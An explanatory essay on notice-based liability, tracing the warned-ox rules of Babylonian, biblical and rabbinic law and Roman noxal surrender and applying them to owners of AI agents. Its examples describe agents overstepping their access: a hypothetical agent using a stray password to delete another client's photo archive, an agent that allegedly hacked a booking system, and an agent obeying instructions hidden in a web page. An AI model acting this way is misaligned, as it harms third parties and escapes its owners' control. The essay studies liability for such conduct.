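# Liability that rises when an owner knows an autonomous agent is dangerous

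## What it means for liability to rise with notice

Notice-based liability is a family of legal rules under which the owner of something that can cause harm by itself owes a victim more, or owes anything at all, only after learning that it is dangerous. Lawyers call this knowledge notice. The owner must have notice of a dangerous propensity, which is a tendency to cause a particular kind of harm, such as a dog's habit of biting strangers. The classic case, found in Babylonian, biblical and rabbinic law, is an ox whose owner has been warned that it is dangerous. The rules have a new use because of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions in the world with little step-by-step human direction. The companies that train these systems sometimes find during testing that they misbehave.

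Suppose an accounting firm sets an AI agent to free up space on a server that the firm shares with other businesses. The agent finds a password in an old settings file, uses it to enter a photographer's account, and deletes an archive of pictures that costs $40,000 to restore. The firm may have had no way of knowing that the agent tended to do this. Or the agent's activity log may have shown it trying stray passwords for six weeks, but nobody at the firm had opened the log. Or the supplier may have written to the firm a month earlier to warn that the agent uses passwords it finds, and the firm left it running anyway. The agent's actions and the photographer's loss are the same in all three cases, but how much the photographer recovers, from nothing to more than the full loss, can still depend on what the firm knew.

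The supplier's letter gave the firm actual notice, which California's Civil Code, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, equates with "express information of a fact". The unread log is a matter of constructive notice, which the same provision describes as notice "imputed by law". A court treats the owner as knowing what a reasonably diligent owner would have known. IRMI's insurance glossary entry, *constructive notice*, calls this a legal fiction, since the knowledge is imputed even though, as here, nobody at the firm knew. For dangerous conditions on land or in buildings, jurors can be given the Judicial Council of California's model instruction, *CACI No. 1011. Constructive Notice Regarding Dangerous Conditions on Property* (2024). Under it, they consider whether the danger was of such a nature, and had lasted long enough, that the owner had time to discover it and then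 repair it, guard against it or warn of it. If jurors applied the same test to the log, six weeks of stray passwords would count for a good deal, while six minutes would count for almost nothing. The instruction also has wording on a duty to make reasonable inspections, so failing to look does not by itself excuse an owner.

### The kinds of liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. In English law, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a person is negligent if they owe a duty of care, fall short of the required standard, and so cause foreseeable harm. The accounting firm would be negligent if it had carelessly given the agent access to the whole server for a job that needed one folder.

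Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took care. Under a strict rule the firm pays the $40,000 even if it tested the agent for a month and watched it every day.

Vicarious liability means being legally responsible for someone else's wrong. A courier company pays when its driver carelessly hits a parked car, even though the company did nothing wrong. This fits AI agents awkwardly, because vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer other than the person who pays, and the agent is software.

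Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish and deter. If the firm had read the supplier's letter and laughed at it, a jury might order it to pay the photographer $100,000 on top of the $40,000. But under the California provision that FindLaw reproduces, the victim must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence.

### What notice can change

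Sometimes notice decides whether the owner is liable at all. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1003. Unsafe Conditions* (2003), a property owner is negligent only if a condition on the property created an unreasonable risk, the owner knew or should have known about it, and the owner failed to repair it, protect people from it or warn them. An owner who neither knew nor should have known owes nothing, and the victim bears the loss. The common-law scienter rule for animals similarly makes a dog keeper's liability depend on what the keeper knows.

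In negligence, notice is necessary but may not be enough. If the accounting firm had acted on the letter and shut the agent out of everything but one folder, and the lock had then failed in some freak way, the firm might still have taken reasonable care. Under a strict rule triggered by notice, it would pay regardless, because it kept the agent running after it knew of the danger. Negligence also requires more care the more an owner knows. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, suggested applying this idea to AI systems by treating them like employees. Their owners would have to supervise them adequately, and more closely after learning of a particular risk.

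Under other rules, the owner is liable from the start, and notice removes a limit on how much they owe. U.S. federal shipping law has such a rule. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30523. General limit of liability*, a shipowner's liability for a collision, among other losses, cannot exceed the value of the vessel and its pending freight, provided the loss happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge". If a ship and freight worth $2 million do $5 million of damage to a pier, an owner who had no part in the fault and did not know of it can limit liability to $2 million, but an owner who knew loses that limit. When people are hurt or killed on seagoing vessels, the law also imputes to the owner what the master or the owner's managing agent knew at or before the start of the voyage. The trade publication MarineLink explains that liability was limited because an owner had a duty to send out a seaworthy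 ship but had no effective control over it once it was at sea.

Finally, notice can make an owner liable for punitive damages as well as compensation. In California, an employer may have to compensate the victim of an employee's wrong even if it knew nothing beforehand. It owes punitive damages for the employee's acts only if more is shown, for example that it authorized or ratified the wrong, or that it knew in advance that the employee was unfit and employed the person "with a conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", according to the text at FindLaw. Having a log of an agent's dangerous behavior but never reading it would be unlikely to meet that last standard.

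Applied to the photographer's $40,000, with an invented ceiling of $3,000 for the price of the agent, and assuming that the firm did nothing about what it knew or should have known, the three kinds of rule come out like this:

| What notice does | Firm knew nothing | Firm never read the log | Firm had the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates liability | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Removes a ceiling | $3,000 | $40,000 if constructive notice counts, otherwise $3,000 | $40,000 |
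| Adds punishment | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 plus punitive damages |

The column for the firm that knew nothing shows the baseline liability, which is what an owner without notice must pay for the same harm. If the baseline is zero, the victim must prove what the owner knew to recover anything, but if it is already full compensation, the owner's knowledge can only add a payment beyond that.

Scholars disagree about the baseline liability rule for AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a prominent line of work that would rely mainly on strict or product liability and skip the inquiry into fault. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence with qualifications, partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different rules for different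 applications and harms. If strict liability applied to all AI harms, notice would matter mostly for punishment.

### Why the question suits agents

The accounting firm chose to run the agent, to give it a certain amount of access to the server, and to leave the log unread. A different choice on any of these might have saved the archive. Unlike someone who swings a hammer and chooses the blow, the firm never chose to delete anybody's photographs, so notice applies to its earlier choices. Once the firm knows about the passwords, leaving the agent unrestrained is a decision about the neighbours' property.

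A court applying a notice rule also doesn't have to decide whether an AI agent can have intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that where liability depends on intention, people who use AI programs might escape it because the programs lack human-like intentions. They propose applying objective standards, and they regard the people who design, deploy and use AI as the real parties in interest. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. Under a notice rule, the court considers the owner's state of mind, so the supplier's letter has the same effect whether or not the agent in any sense meant to trespass.

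Prediction is the harder problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the mail program, write the text and press send. But an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and the user cannot always foresee them. Developers may then argue that a harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a new or obscure way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, rejects that defence because it puts responsibility in the wrong place. Notice of a propensity weakens the defence further. The supplier's letter gave enough notice by disclosing that the agent uses passwords nobody gave it, even though it did not mention the photographer or the settings file.

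An owner who knows only that AI agents sometimes go wrong knows very little about what to restrain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that negligence claims against users may become more relevant as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. That is plausible, but such vague knowledge seems a poor basis for treating one owner more harshly than another.

### Who owns an AI agent

The owner in the example so far has been the accounting firm, but several parties could be treated as the owner. The developer is the company that trains the model, the program at the core of the agent. The deployer is the company or person that puts the model to use, for instance by connecting it to tools and selling it as a server-cleaning service. The user gives the agent its task. One company can fill all of these roles. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, adds the cloud provider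 that hosts the model. The same article describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. The user wanted the place, but a company in one of the other roles may well have been better able to stop the hacking.

The more useful test is therefore who could have restrained the agent, not who owns it in the everyday sense. A developer can retrain a model or withhold it, and a deployer can limit what the agent can access, but a user can sometimes only stop the agent, and sometimes not even that. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public documentation for 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. They found none for four agents that operate autonomously. With some browser agents, users cannot easily step in until the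 task is over. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when an agent creates further agents and the developer's design keeps the user from seeing what those agents do, the user's failure to intervene should not relieve the developer of liability.

In a 2026 statement on AI harms under English law, an expert panel called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the view that developers are more likely to be liable for what a system does in autonomous mode if it can do more without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. But Burges Salmon notes that the panel thought developers of general-purpose models were unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Liability would then depend a good deal on what a developer had tested and what it learned.

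An evaluation is a structured test, run before or after release, of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might leave a password in a simulated server and record how often the agent uses it. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's evaluations and known problems.

The model's developer usually has the most evaluation results. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and all three companies publish system cards. But the researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four agents had a system card of their own. These figures cover only documents that were public at the end of 2025, so some companies may have unreleased results. Still, a business that builds an agent on another company's model generally cannot inspect the model's underlying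 behavior.

The developer's knowledge is also incomplete, because an agent's behavior depends on the tools and freedom it gets, and the company that trained the model may never see those. The deployer and the user know the setting, and one of them may hold the log, or neither may. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents offered users no monitoring of their usage, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. An accounting firm using one of those agents would have had no record of the six weeks of stray passwords. *Acting with AI* argues that the absence of such records is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

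For some agents, there may be no one to notify. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* that agents differ in how dangerous they are and in how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible party who can control them. He expects some agents to keep running after their task has lapsed, like stray dogs, and others to sit under so many layers of other agents that no one can trace them to a person.

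## The warned ox in Babylonian, biblical and rabbinic law

Some of the oldest surviving notice rules made an ox owner's liability depend on whether anyone had told the owner that the animal gored. They come from Eshnunna, a city east of the Tigris, and from Babylon, whose king Hammurabi ruled from 1792 to 1750 BCE and conquered Eshnunna late in his reign. Exodus has a similar rule, which the rabbis of the Mishnah and the Talmud later developed in great detail. Yaron (1966), in *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws*, thought these four bodies of law were actually linked, although they span some 2,000 years.

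### What the ancient laws required

The sums in this table are in shekels of silver.

| Laws | Nobody had warned the owner | The owner ignored a warning | Who gave the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eshnunna 53–55 | Ox killed: the two owners divide the price of the live ox and the carcass. Person killed: no rule | Free person killed: 40. Slave killed: 15 | The authorities |
| Hammurabi 250–252 | Free person killed: nothing | Free person killed: 30. Slave killed: 20 | The owner's district |
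| Exodus 21:28–36 | Ox killed: the two owners divide the price of the live ox and the carcass. Person killed: the people stone the ox, and the owner goes free | Ox killed: the owner gives an ox for the dead one. Person killed: the people stone the ox, and the owner dies or pays a ransom | Not stated |

In Babylon, the family of a man gored to death in the street had a claim only if the ox was known to gore and its owner had ignored a warning from his district. The owner then owed 30 shekels. Wright (2019), in *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi*, translates the neglected precautions as filing the horns and controlling the ox. At Eshnunna, the authorities gave the warning, according to the translation in *Torah and Ancient Near-Eastern Law (2)*, a lesson from Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious college. The meaning of the verb for what the owner then failed to do is uncertain,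 but Yaron thought the city's parallel laws on dogs and walls made it clear enough. The warning came from a public body in both places, so a neighbour's complaint may not have counted.

Exodus is vaguer about the warning. If the victim is a person, someone must have warned the owner, but the verse doesn't specify who. If the victim is another ox, it is enough that the goring ox "was in the habit of goring" and that this "is known" (translation used in Lockshin 2022, *After the Ten Commandments*). Read literally, the first verse requires actual notice, while the second could cover an owner who hadn't heard what everybody else knew. The rabbis later applied the same formal procedure to both cases.

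Under another law of Eshnunna, the owner of a sagging wall faced a capital charge, by decree of the king, if he ignored a formal notice and the wall fell and killed someone. An owner who had been warned about his ox risked only a payment of 40 shekels. Jackson, in *The Goring Ox Again*, thinks that the law once treated the two cases alike and that a reform changed only the penalty for walls.

Wright argues that whoever wrote the Exodus laws worked directly from Hammurabi's. Both cover the ox with no record of goring, the known gorer and the death of a slave, in that order. He dates the Exodus collection to between 740 and 640 BCE, when Assyria dominated the region and trainee scribes still copied Hammurabi's laws. Wright acknowledges that most scholars think the connection was distant and indirect. But if he is right, the writers of Exodus knew a rule under which the warned owner paid 30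 shekels, and deliberately replaced it with a harsher one.

### Why Exodus stones the ox and condemns its owner

Neither Eshnunna's laws nor Hammurabi's require the ox to be killed. Some scholars conclude that Exodus treats the animal as a murderer, an archaic idea that the Mesopotamians had outgrown. Others see a religious belief that human life is so valuable that even an animal must answer for taking it. They cite Genesis 9:5, where God promises to demand an accounting from every beast that kills a human.

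Jackson rejects both views. He points out that nobody stones a murderer in the Bible's homicide laws. The victim's kinsman pursued the killer and was expected to kill him on the spot, no doubt usually with a sword. Stoning needed a crowd, and in the older stories crowds threaten it when they are frightened, as when Moses feared that the Israelites would stone him because they had no water. The closest parallel is in Exodus 19, where God tells the people to stone or shoot any person or animal that touches Mount Sinai, intentionally or not, so that nobody has to touch the offender. On this account, people stoned a killer ox because it was dangerous and they didn't want to go near it. Jackson suggests that a semi-nomadic group might even have settled for driving it into the desert.

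If danger were the only reason to kill the ox, however, the owner could have slaughtered it and sold the beef, but Exodus forbids anyone to eat it. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Mishpatim*, a religious essay on the passage, makes this point and concludes that the stoning is a punishment for taking a human life. It adds that a law about open pits separates the laws on oxen that kill people from those on oxen that kill other oxen, as if the second group belonged with damage to property. Jackson explains the ban on the meat by another verse in Exodus, which forbids eating animals torn in the field, since a stoned carcass is in much the same state. The order of the laws is some evidence that their compilers treated human victims as a separate class, but it doesn't settle why the ox was stoned.

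Another explanation is that the stoning punishes the owner. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, thought that losing the ox would make its owner more careful, and Lockshin quotes a similar view from the later commentator Shadal. But a penalty for carelessness fits rabbinic law poorly, because the ox dies whether or not its owner had notice that it was dangerous, and even if it has no owner.

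The owner's punishment depends on whether he had been warned. The standard Hebrew text condemns the warned owner because he "did not guard" the ox. Jackson prefers the ancient Greek translation, which implies a Hebrew verb one letter different, meaning that he did not destroy it. On that reading, the warned owner had a duty to kill the ox, and the death penalty mirrors his failure to do so. This would also help to explain why the Babylonians only charged money, since their owner's offence was failing to file the ox's horns, and no penalty could sensibly mirror that. Jackson's theory depends on altering the standard Hebrew text, and he admits that nobody can be certain why the two traditions differ.

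Even a warned owner could live if the victim's family accepted a ransom. On Jackson's reading, the family decided whether to accept a ransom and set the amount, and the owner could not bargain. The rabbis later held that no human court could execute the owner and that the verse meant death at the hands of Heaven. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explained that a court puts a man to death for a murder he commits, not for one his ox commits. Jackson thinks the verse cannot originally have meant death at the hands of Heaven, because the ransom provision suggests that people were to carry out the law.

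### Half damages for a tam, full damages for a mu'ad

The Mishnah is a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, and the Babylonian Talmud records several centuries of debate about it. In the tractate Bava Kamma, both distinguish a tam, an ox with no established habit of goring, from a mu'ad, an ox whose owner has been formally warned of the habit. The Talmud-study website Hadran translates the terms as "innocuous" and "forewarned". According to a mishnah quoted in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15*, the owner of a tam pays half the damage, and only from the sale of the ox that did it. The owner of a mu'ad pays for all the damage, from his best property.

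Suppose an ox worth 200 dinars is gored to death and its carcass is worth 50. The dead ox's owner keeps the carcass, so the loss is 150. The owner of a tam owes half of that, 75, but if the tam is worth 40, the victim gets only 40. This cap resembles the Roman owner's right to hand over the animal instead of paying. The owner of a mu'ad owes the full 150 even if the mu'ad is worth 40. Either way, the victim bears any later fall in the carcass's value before the trial.

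Exodus tells the two owners to divide the live ox and the dead one. In a mishnah that Lockshin quotes, Rabbi Judah applies this to two oxen worth 200 each and a carcass worth 50. Each owner takes 100 from the live ox and 25 from the dead one, so each loses 75, the same as under the rule of half damages.

If the goring ox is worth 40 dinars, however, a literal division gives each owner 20 for half the ox and 25 for half the carcass. The gorer's owner started with 40 and now has 45, so he gains five dinars from the goring. Jackson reports that Rashi noticed this problem. The rabbis' rule avoids it by letting the victim keep the whole carcass and take the whole goring ox, which together are worth 90 dinars.

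#### Why an owner who confessed paid nothing

Two Babylonian rabbis disagreed about why the owner of a tam, an ox with no established record of goring, pays half the damage. Rav Pappa thought that ordinary oxen need guarding, so the owner should pay in full, but God took pity on owners who had not yet had a warning. Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, thought that ordinary oxen are safe enough without guarding, so the owner should pay nothing, but God imposed a fine to make people watch their animals. On either view, the owner pays 75 dinars for damage of 150.

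The Talmud finally rules that half damages are a fine, although its argument had pointed the other way. A mishnah elsewhere states that anyone who pays more than the damage does not pay on the basis of his own admission. This implies that someone who pays less than the damage does, which would make half damages ordinary compensation. The Talmud first treats this implication as a conclusive refutation of Rav Huna, then answers it. An owner also pays half when an animal kicks up pebbles that break something, and by tradition that payment is compensation. The Mishnah therefore could not have given one rule for everyone who pays less than the damage, so its silence about them does not show that half damages are compensation in other cases.

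In rabbinic law nobody pays a fine on his own confession. Because half damages counted as a fine, the owner of a tam who admitted in court that his ox had killed his neighbour's owed nothing on that admission, while the owner of a mu'ad who confessed owed the full 150. Only ordained judges could impose fines, and ordination took place only in the Land of Israel, so courts in Babylonia could not collect half damages. A victim who had already seized some of the owner's property could keep it, and could also insist that the owner go to the Land of Israel for trial. Whether or not the victim recovered any money, the Babylonian court could excommunicate the owner until he got rid of the danger.

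#### Damage that needs no warning

The owner pays in full from the start for some kinds of harm. The Mishnah lists five acts for which an ordinary animal is a tam: goring, pushing, biting, crouching on things and kicking. But every animal is a mu'ad for eating food that suits it and for breaking things as it walks. A human being is a mu'ad for any damage he does, even asleep, according to a passage in Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a collection of Jewish texts for teaching. Wolves, lions, bears, leopards and snakes are mu'ad even if they have never hurt anyone, which is close to how the common law treats wild animals. Rabbi Elazar made an exception for tame ones, but not for snakes.

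The owner's liability depends on whether the behavior is normal for the animal. The Talmud discusses a dog that ate lambs and a cat that ate a chicken. If the prey was large, eating it was abnormal and the owner owed only the half-damages fine, but if it was small, eating it was normal and the owner owed full damages. Owners don't need a warning about what all cats do, so a warning matters when an animal behaves unusually for its kind.

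### How an ox gains and loses the status

The rabbis disagreed about how much evidence makes an ox a mu'ad. In the mishnah translated in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 23*, Rabbi Judah requires witnesses that the ox gored on three different days, while Rabbi Meir accepts three gorings even on a single day. Rabbi Meir reasoned that if gorings spread over several days make an owner liable, gorings in quick succession must make him liable all the more. His opponents replied that in the laws of ritual purity, three discharges of blood on consecutive days make a woman impure but three on the same day do not.

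Rabbi Judah and Rabbi Meir also disagreed about how an ox becomes a tam again. Judah required three days without goring, while Meir required that children be able to pet the ox without being gored. Rabbi Yosei agreed with Judah about how an ox becomes a mu'ad and with Meir about how it stops being one. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 24* translates the Talmud's discussion, which records a ruling that the law follows Yosei on both points. An ox therefore becomes a mu'ad after three days of goring, but three days without goring don't make it a tam again if nothing provoked it during that time.

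It is unclear which goring first makes the owner liable for full damages. Abaye, a leading Babylonian rabbi, counted four gorings in the wording of Exodus, while his colleague Rava counted three. A medieval commentary, available on Sefaria, argues that both meant the fourth goring and disagreed over whether it could happen on the same day as the third.

The court has an ox stoned the first time it kills a person, so it is hard to see how such an animal could build up a record. According to the Har Etzion essay on the stoning, Rav Ashi's solution was an ox that had gored three people who were still alive when it gored the fourth.

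#### Does the testimony describe the ox or warn the man?

The Talmud asks whether the three days are meant to establish that the ox has a habit of goring or to give its owner three separate warnings. The answer matters if three groups of witnesses all come to court on one day and testify about gorings on three earlier days. The ox is now a mu'ad if the purpose is to establish its habit, but if the purpose is to warn the owner, he can object that he has only just heard about the gorings.

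The rabbis look for the answer in a rule about false witnesses. If three pairs testify to three gorings and all are found to have lied, the six witnesses share the extra half of the damages that they tried to make the owner pay. This seems fair if they came together to have the ox declared a mu'ad. But if they had come on three separate days to warn the owner, the first pair could say they didn't know others would follow, so the three days must concern the ox.

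Rav Kahana objected that even witnesses who came on the same day could claim that they only wanted half damages for one goring and knew nothing of the others' plans. The Talmud offers several replies, for instance that the witnesses had been signalling to one another. In another, Ravina imagines witnesses who know the owner but cannot identify the ox. They can't be seeking half damages, because those come only from the body of a particular animal, so they must be warning the owner that there is a gorer somewhere in his herd and that he must guard all of it.

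An ox becomes a mu'ad only if witnesses testify before both the owner and a court. Testimony given in the owner's absence does not count, and neither does a private warning. The supplier's letter to the accounting firm would not have met this standard, because no court was involved. The rule requires much more than actual notice, and it leaves little room to dispute later what the owner knew.

#### When the ox changes hands

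If an ox belongs to a child or a mentally incompetent person, the court appoints a steward and gives the warning to the steward. If the owner later grows up or recovers and takes the ox back, Rabbi Meir holds that it becomes a tam again, while Rabbi Yosei holds that it remains a mu'ad, according to Hadran's *Bava Kamma 39*. Meir's view makes sense if the status depends on who received the warning, and Yosei's if it depends on the animal. The same reasoning seems to apply when an ox is sold.

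Borrowers, renters and people who look after an ox for its owner take on the owner's liability for it. Rava discusses a man who agrees to mind an ox without pay, knowing that it gores. The man must pay for the harm it does to others, because he presumably accepted that risk when he took the animal, but not for injuries that other oxen do to it, which he presumably did not consider.

In Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 46a*, Rav would cancel the sale of an ox that turns out to be a gorer, because the buyer wanted it for work. Shmuel lets the seller reply that he sold it for meat. They disagree only about cases where the buyer deals in oxen for both purposes and beef is so expensive that the price doesn't show which he wanted.

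### What the warning covers

A warning about one kind of victim may not extend to another. The mishnah in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 37* describes oxen that are mu'ad for other oxen but not for other species, for people but not for animals, or for small animals but not for large ones. The owner pays full damages for victims the warning covers and half damages for the rest. Rabbi Judah applied the same rule to an ox that gored only on the Sabbath, so its owner paid in full for Sabbath gorings and half for weekday ones. Traditional explanations for such behavior are that a day without work makes the ox unruly, or that it doesn't recognize people in their best clothes. The ox becomes a tam again after three peaceful Sabbaths.

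Two later rabbis read this mishnah differently, and in effect disagreed about who bears the risk when a known danger takes a slightly new form. Rav Zevid read it as describing an ox that is mu'ad for its own species "and is not" mu'ad for others, meaning that it has shown itself harmless to them. Without such proof, an ox that gores oxen is mu'ad for everything. Rav Pappa left out the "and", and took the mishnah to mean that an ox that is mu'ad for its own species is therefore not mu'ad for others until shown to be. If an ox that has gored three oxen then kills a donkey, and nothing else is known about it, the owner pays in full under Rav Zevid's rule and half under Rav Pappa's.

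Even on Rav Pappa's view, an ox that gores an ox, a donkey and a camel is a mu'ad for all species. An ox that gores every other ox it meets is a mu'ad for alternate oxen. Rav held that a warning about the right horn does not cover the left. The rabbis of the Talmud did not resolve the case of an ox that gores three oxen, then a donkey, then a camel. Counting the third ox with the first two makes the animal a mu'ad only for oxen, while counting it with the donkey and the camel makes it a mu'ad for all species.

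#### Oxen that people provoke

An ox trained to fight in a stadium is not put to death if it kills someone, because Exodus speaks of an ox that gores, and the rabbis took this to exclude an ox that people have induced to gore. The Talmud asks whether such an ox could still be sacrificed, which is ordinarily forbidden for an ox that has killed a person. Rav regards it as having acted under compulsion, according to the Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma 40a-b* (2016). An ox is also spared if it kills by accident, such as by scratching itself against a wall that falls on a man, or by charging at an animal and killing a person instead. According to Hadran's *Bava Kamma 44*, Shmuel would still make the owner pay a ransom in these cases, but Rav would not.

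A harder case is a man who sets another person's dog on a passer-by. The rabbis exempt the man because he caused the damage only indirectly and the dog isn't his. The dog's owner can argue that he did nothing to it, but he can also be faulted for keeping a dog he knew would attack when urged on. The Talmud considers two proofs that the owner is liable and rejects both. The same question arises when an AI agent obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. The stranger provoked the harm, but the owner may have known that the agent was easy to manipulate.

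### How well the owner must guard a mu'ad

Suppose the owner ties up the ox or locks it in, properly but not perfectly, and it gets out and does 150 dinars of damage. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 45* sets out four opinions on the owner's liability. Rabbi Meir holds the owner liable whether the ox is a tam or a mu'ad, because both need better guarding than that. Rabbi Eliezer ben Jacob lets the owner off in both cases.

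Rabbi Judah, surprisingly, makes the owner of the tam pay his 75 and lets the owner of the mu'ad off altogether. His reason is that Exodus imposes full damages on the owner of a mu'ad who "has not secured it", and this owner has secured it, while the verse about the tam has no such condition. A warning can therefore leave a careful owner better off. This makes some sense, since an owner who ties up his ox after a warning has done what the warning was meant to make him do.

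Many rabbis were uncomfortable with this result. Rav Adda bar Ahava read Judah as cancelling only the half that the warning had added, so the owner still owes 75. The same disagreement continued centuries later. Maimonides exempted the owner of a guarded mu'ad completely, according to the notes in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Damages to Property*. Rabbenu Asher and others objected that the law should not treat this owner more leniently than the owner of an ordinary ox.

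Rabbi Eliezer (not Eliezer ben Jacob) said that the only adequate guard is a knife, meaning that the owner should slaughter the animal because no rope or gate protects him from liability. Rabba tried to base this on the words "has not secured it", which he took to mean that a mu'ad can no longer be secured. Abaye objected that Exodus uses similar words about a man who digs a pit and does "not cover it", and everyone agrees that a proper cover protects him. Abaye instead based the ruling on a verse in Deuteronomy against bringing blood upon one's house, from which Rabbi Natan had derived that nobody may keep a vicious dog or a rickety ladder at home. Jackson notes that Eliezer was known for handing down ancient traditions, and his opinion matches the Greek version of Exodus, in which the warned owner is at fault for not destroying the ox.

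Maimonides, despite his leniency about damages, also thought it a religious duty to slaughter a habitual gorer. The Talmud reports that when goats awaiting slaughter in the market kept damaging other people's property, the court warned their owner two or three times. If he ignored the warnings, it told him to have the goats slaughtered and collect his money at the butcher's. The court could insist on this because he was going to have them slaughtered anyway.

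### Applying the categories to AI

Jewish Vues' recent *AI and Bava Kamma* considers which of the Bible's sources of damage an AI agent most resembles: an ox, a pit, a fire or a human servant. Liability for each has exceptions. The owner of a pit does not pay for damage to equipment, so if AI were a pit, the victim of a crash would recover nothing for the car. Someone who lights a fire does not pay for hidden goods, and the essay suggests that financial records might count as hidden. An ox seems closer, because it acts independently. In the essay's example, a user asks an agent to move money between the user's own accounts, and the agent decides to move other people's money there too.

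An AI's owner might not be liable at all if the AI is comparable to a servant. In rabbinic law a master does not pay for damage his servant does, because, according to the Talmud, an angry servant could otherwise ruin him on purpose. A later authority explained that people differ from oxen here because they are intelligent. The same reasoning might exempt the owner of an AI that is intelligent in the relevant way. According to the essay, the answer depends on an older dispute. Rabbi Meir Auerbach thought that the Torah made the master liable and that the rabbis later exempted him to prevent mischief. That exemption presumably would not extend to software, so the AI's owner would pay. Rabbi Avraham Karelitz thought that the Torah never made the master liable, in which case the AI's owner would not pay either. The essay suggests that the manufacturer may be responsible when the AI malfunctions,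 and that otherwise the user presumably is, as with a gun.

The Sefaria collection on AI has students argue for each category in turn. The pit stands for something under its owner's direct control, the ox for something somewhat unpredictable, and the fire for something utterly unpredictable. The collection concludes that a person may still have to answer to Heaven even if no court would hold them liable for damages. This draws on a rule about people who cause damage indirectly in the *Shulchan Aruch*, the standard code of Jewish law.

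If the accounting firm's agent counted as an ox, the firm's liability would depend heavily on whether it had been warned. The firm would owe half of the photographer's $40,000 loss, up to the agent's $3,000 value, if the agent were a tam, and the whole $40,000 if it were a mu'ad. But a court would first have to decide whether using a stray password is like goring or like eating. If most agents use whatever passwords they find, the behavior is normal for the species, like eating, and the firm would owe the full amount even without a warning.

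## Roman noxal surrender and the master who knew

A Roman owner was liable for damage done by his animals and slaves even if he knew nothing about it, but he could usually avoid paying by handing over the animal or slave responsible. Lawyers call this noxal surrender, from *noxa*, a harmful act. A master who knew what his slave was doing and could have stopped it lost this option and owed the whole sum. Knowledge removed a limit on the owner's liability, as it does for American shipowners today, whereas a Babylonian ox owner became liable only after a warning.

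Most of the evidence comes from the Digest, a collection of excerpts from earlier jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in 533 CE. *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932) contains an English translation of the relevant book. The main jurists in that book, Gaius, Ulpian and Paul, wrote in the second and early third centuries CE, but they were interpreting much older laws. The Twelve Tables, Rome's first written code, date from about 450 BCE, and the lex Aquilia, a statute on wrongful damage to property, dates from the third century BCE.

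### The action for damage by animals

According to Ulpian, the Twelve Tables gave a claim against the owner of any four-footed animal that did damage. The owner had to surrender the animal or pay for the harm. Modern scholars call this claim the *actio de pauperie*. Ulpian defined *pauperies* as damage without any legal wrong, since an animal lacks reason and so cannot do wrong. The owner was liable no matter how careful he had been. Gaius added that an injured free person could recover medical costs and lost work, but nothing for disfigurement, because a free person's body could not be valued in money.

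The claim covered only harm that came from the animal's own wildness. An owner was liable if his horse kicked someone who was stroking it, but if the horse kicked because somebody had wounded it, the person who wounded it was liable. A mule driver who overloaded his mules was liable if the load fell on a passer-by. When a vicious dog broke away from the person leading it, that person was liable if someone else could have held it more securely. When two rams fought and one died, the dead ram's owner had a claim only if the other ram had started the fight.

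Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de Pauperie*, argues that the jurists in these cases were looking for the source of the harm. He points out that Ulpian's remark about reason contradicts some scholars' view that they were judging whether the animal was at fault. In his view, the owner bore the risk that a tame animal would suddenly turn wild, but the claim was generally unavailable when a person's carelessness had provoked the animal. The careless person then owed damages under the lex Aquilia and could not hand over an animal instead of paying.

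### From revenge to a cap on the owner's loss

Victims had a similar claim when a slave, or a son still under his father's legal power, stole or did damage. Nobody could sue a slave, so the victim sued the master. Klausberger argues that the claim was originally meant to reach the culprit, who would otherwise have gone unpunished because he belonged to someone else's household. He compares a law that Plutarch attributed to the Athenian lawgiver Solon, which required the owner of a dog that bit someone to hand it over to the victim with a collar and a cord three cubits long. The victim received no compensation but could take revenge on the dog.

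The Twelve Tables put surrender of the animal first but let its owner pay instead. By the time of Gaius the order had reversed, and the owner owed money unless he chose to hand over the culprit. Surrender now limited the owner's loss, and Gaius explained in his *Institutes* (4.75) that it would be unjust for the wickedness of sons or slaves to cost a father or master anything "beyond their own value". Klausberger extends the same account to animals, although he concedes there is no direct evidence that the early Romans held animals themselves responsible.

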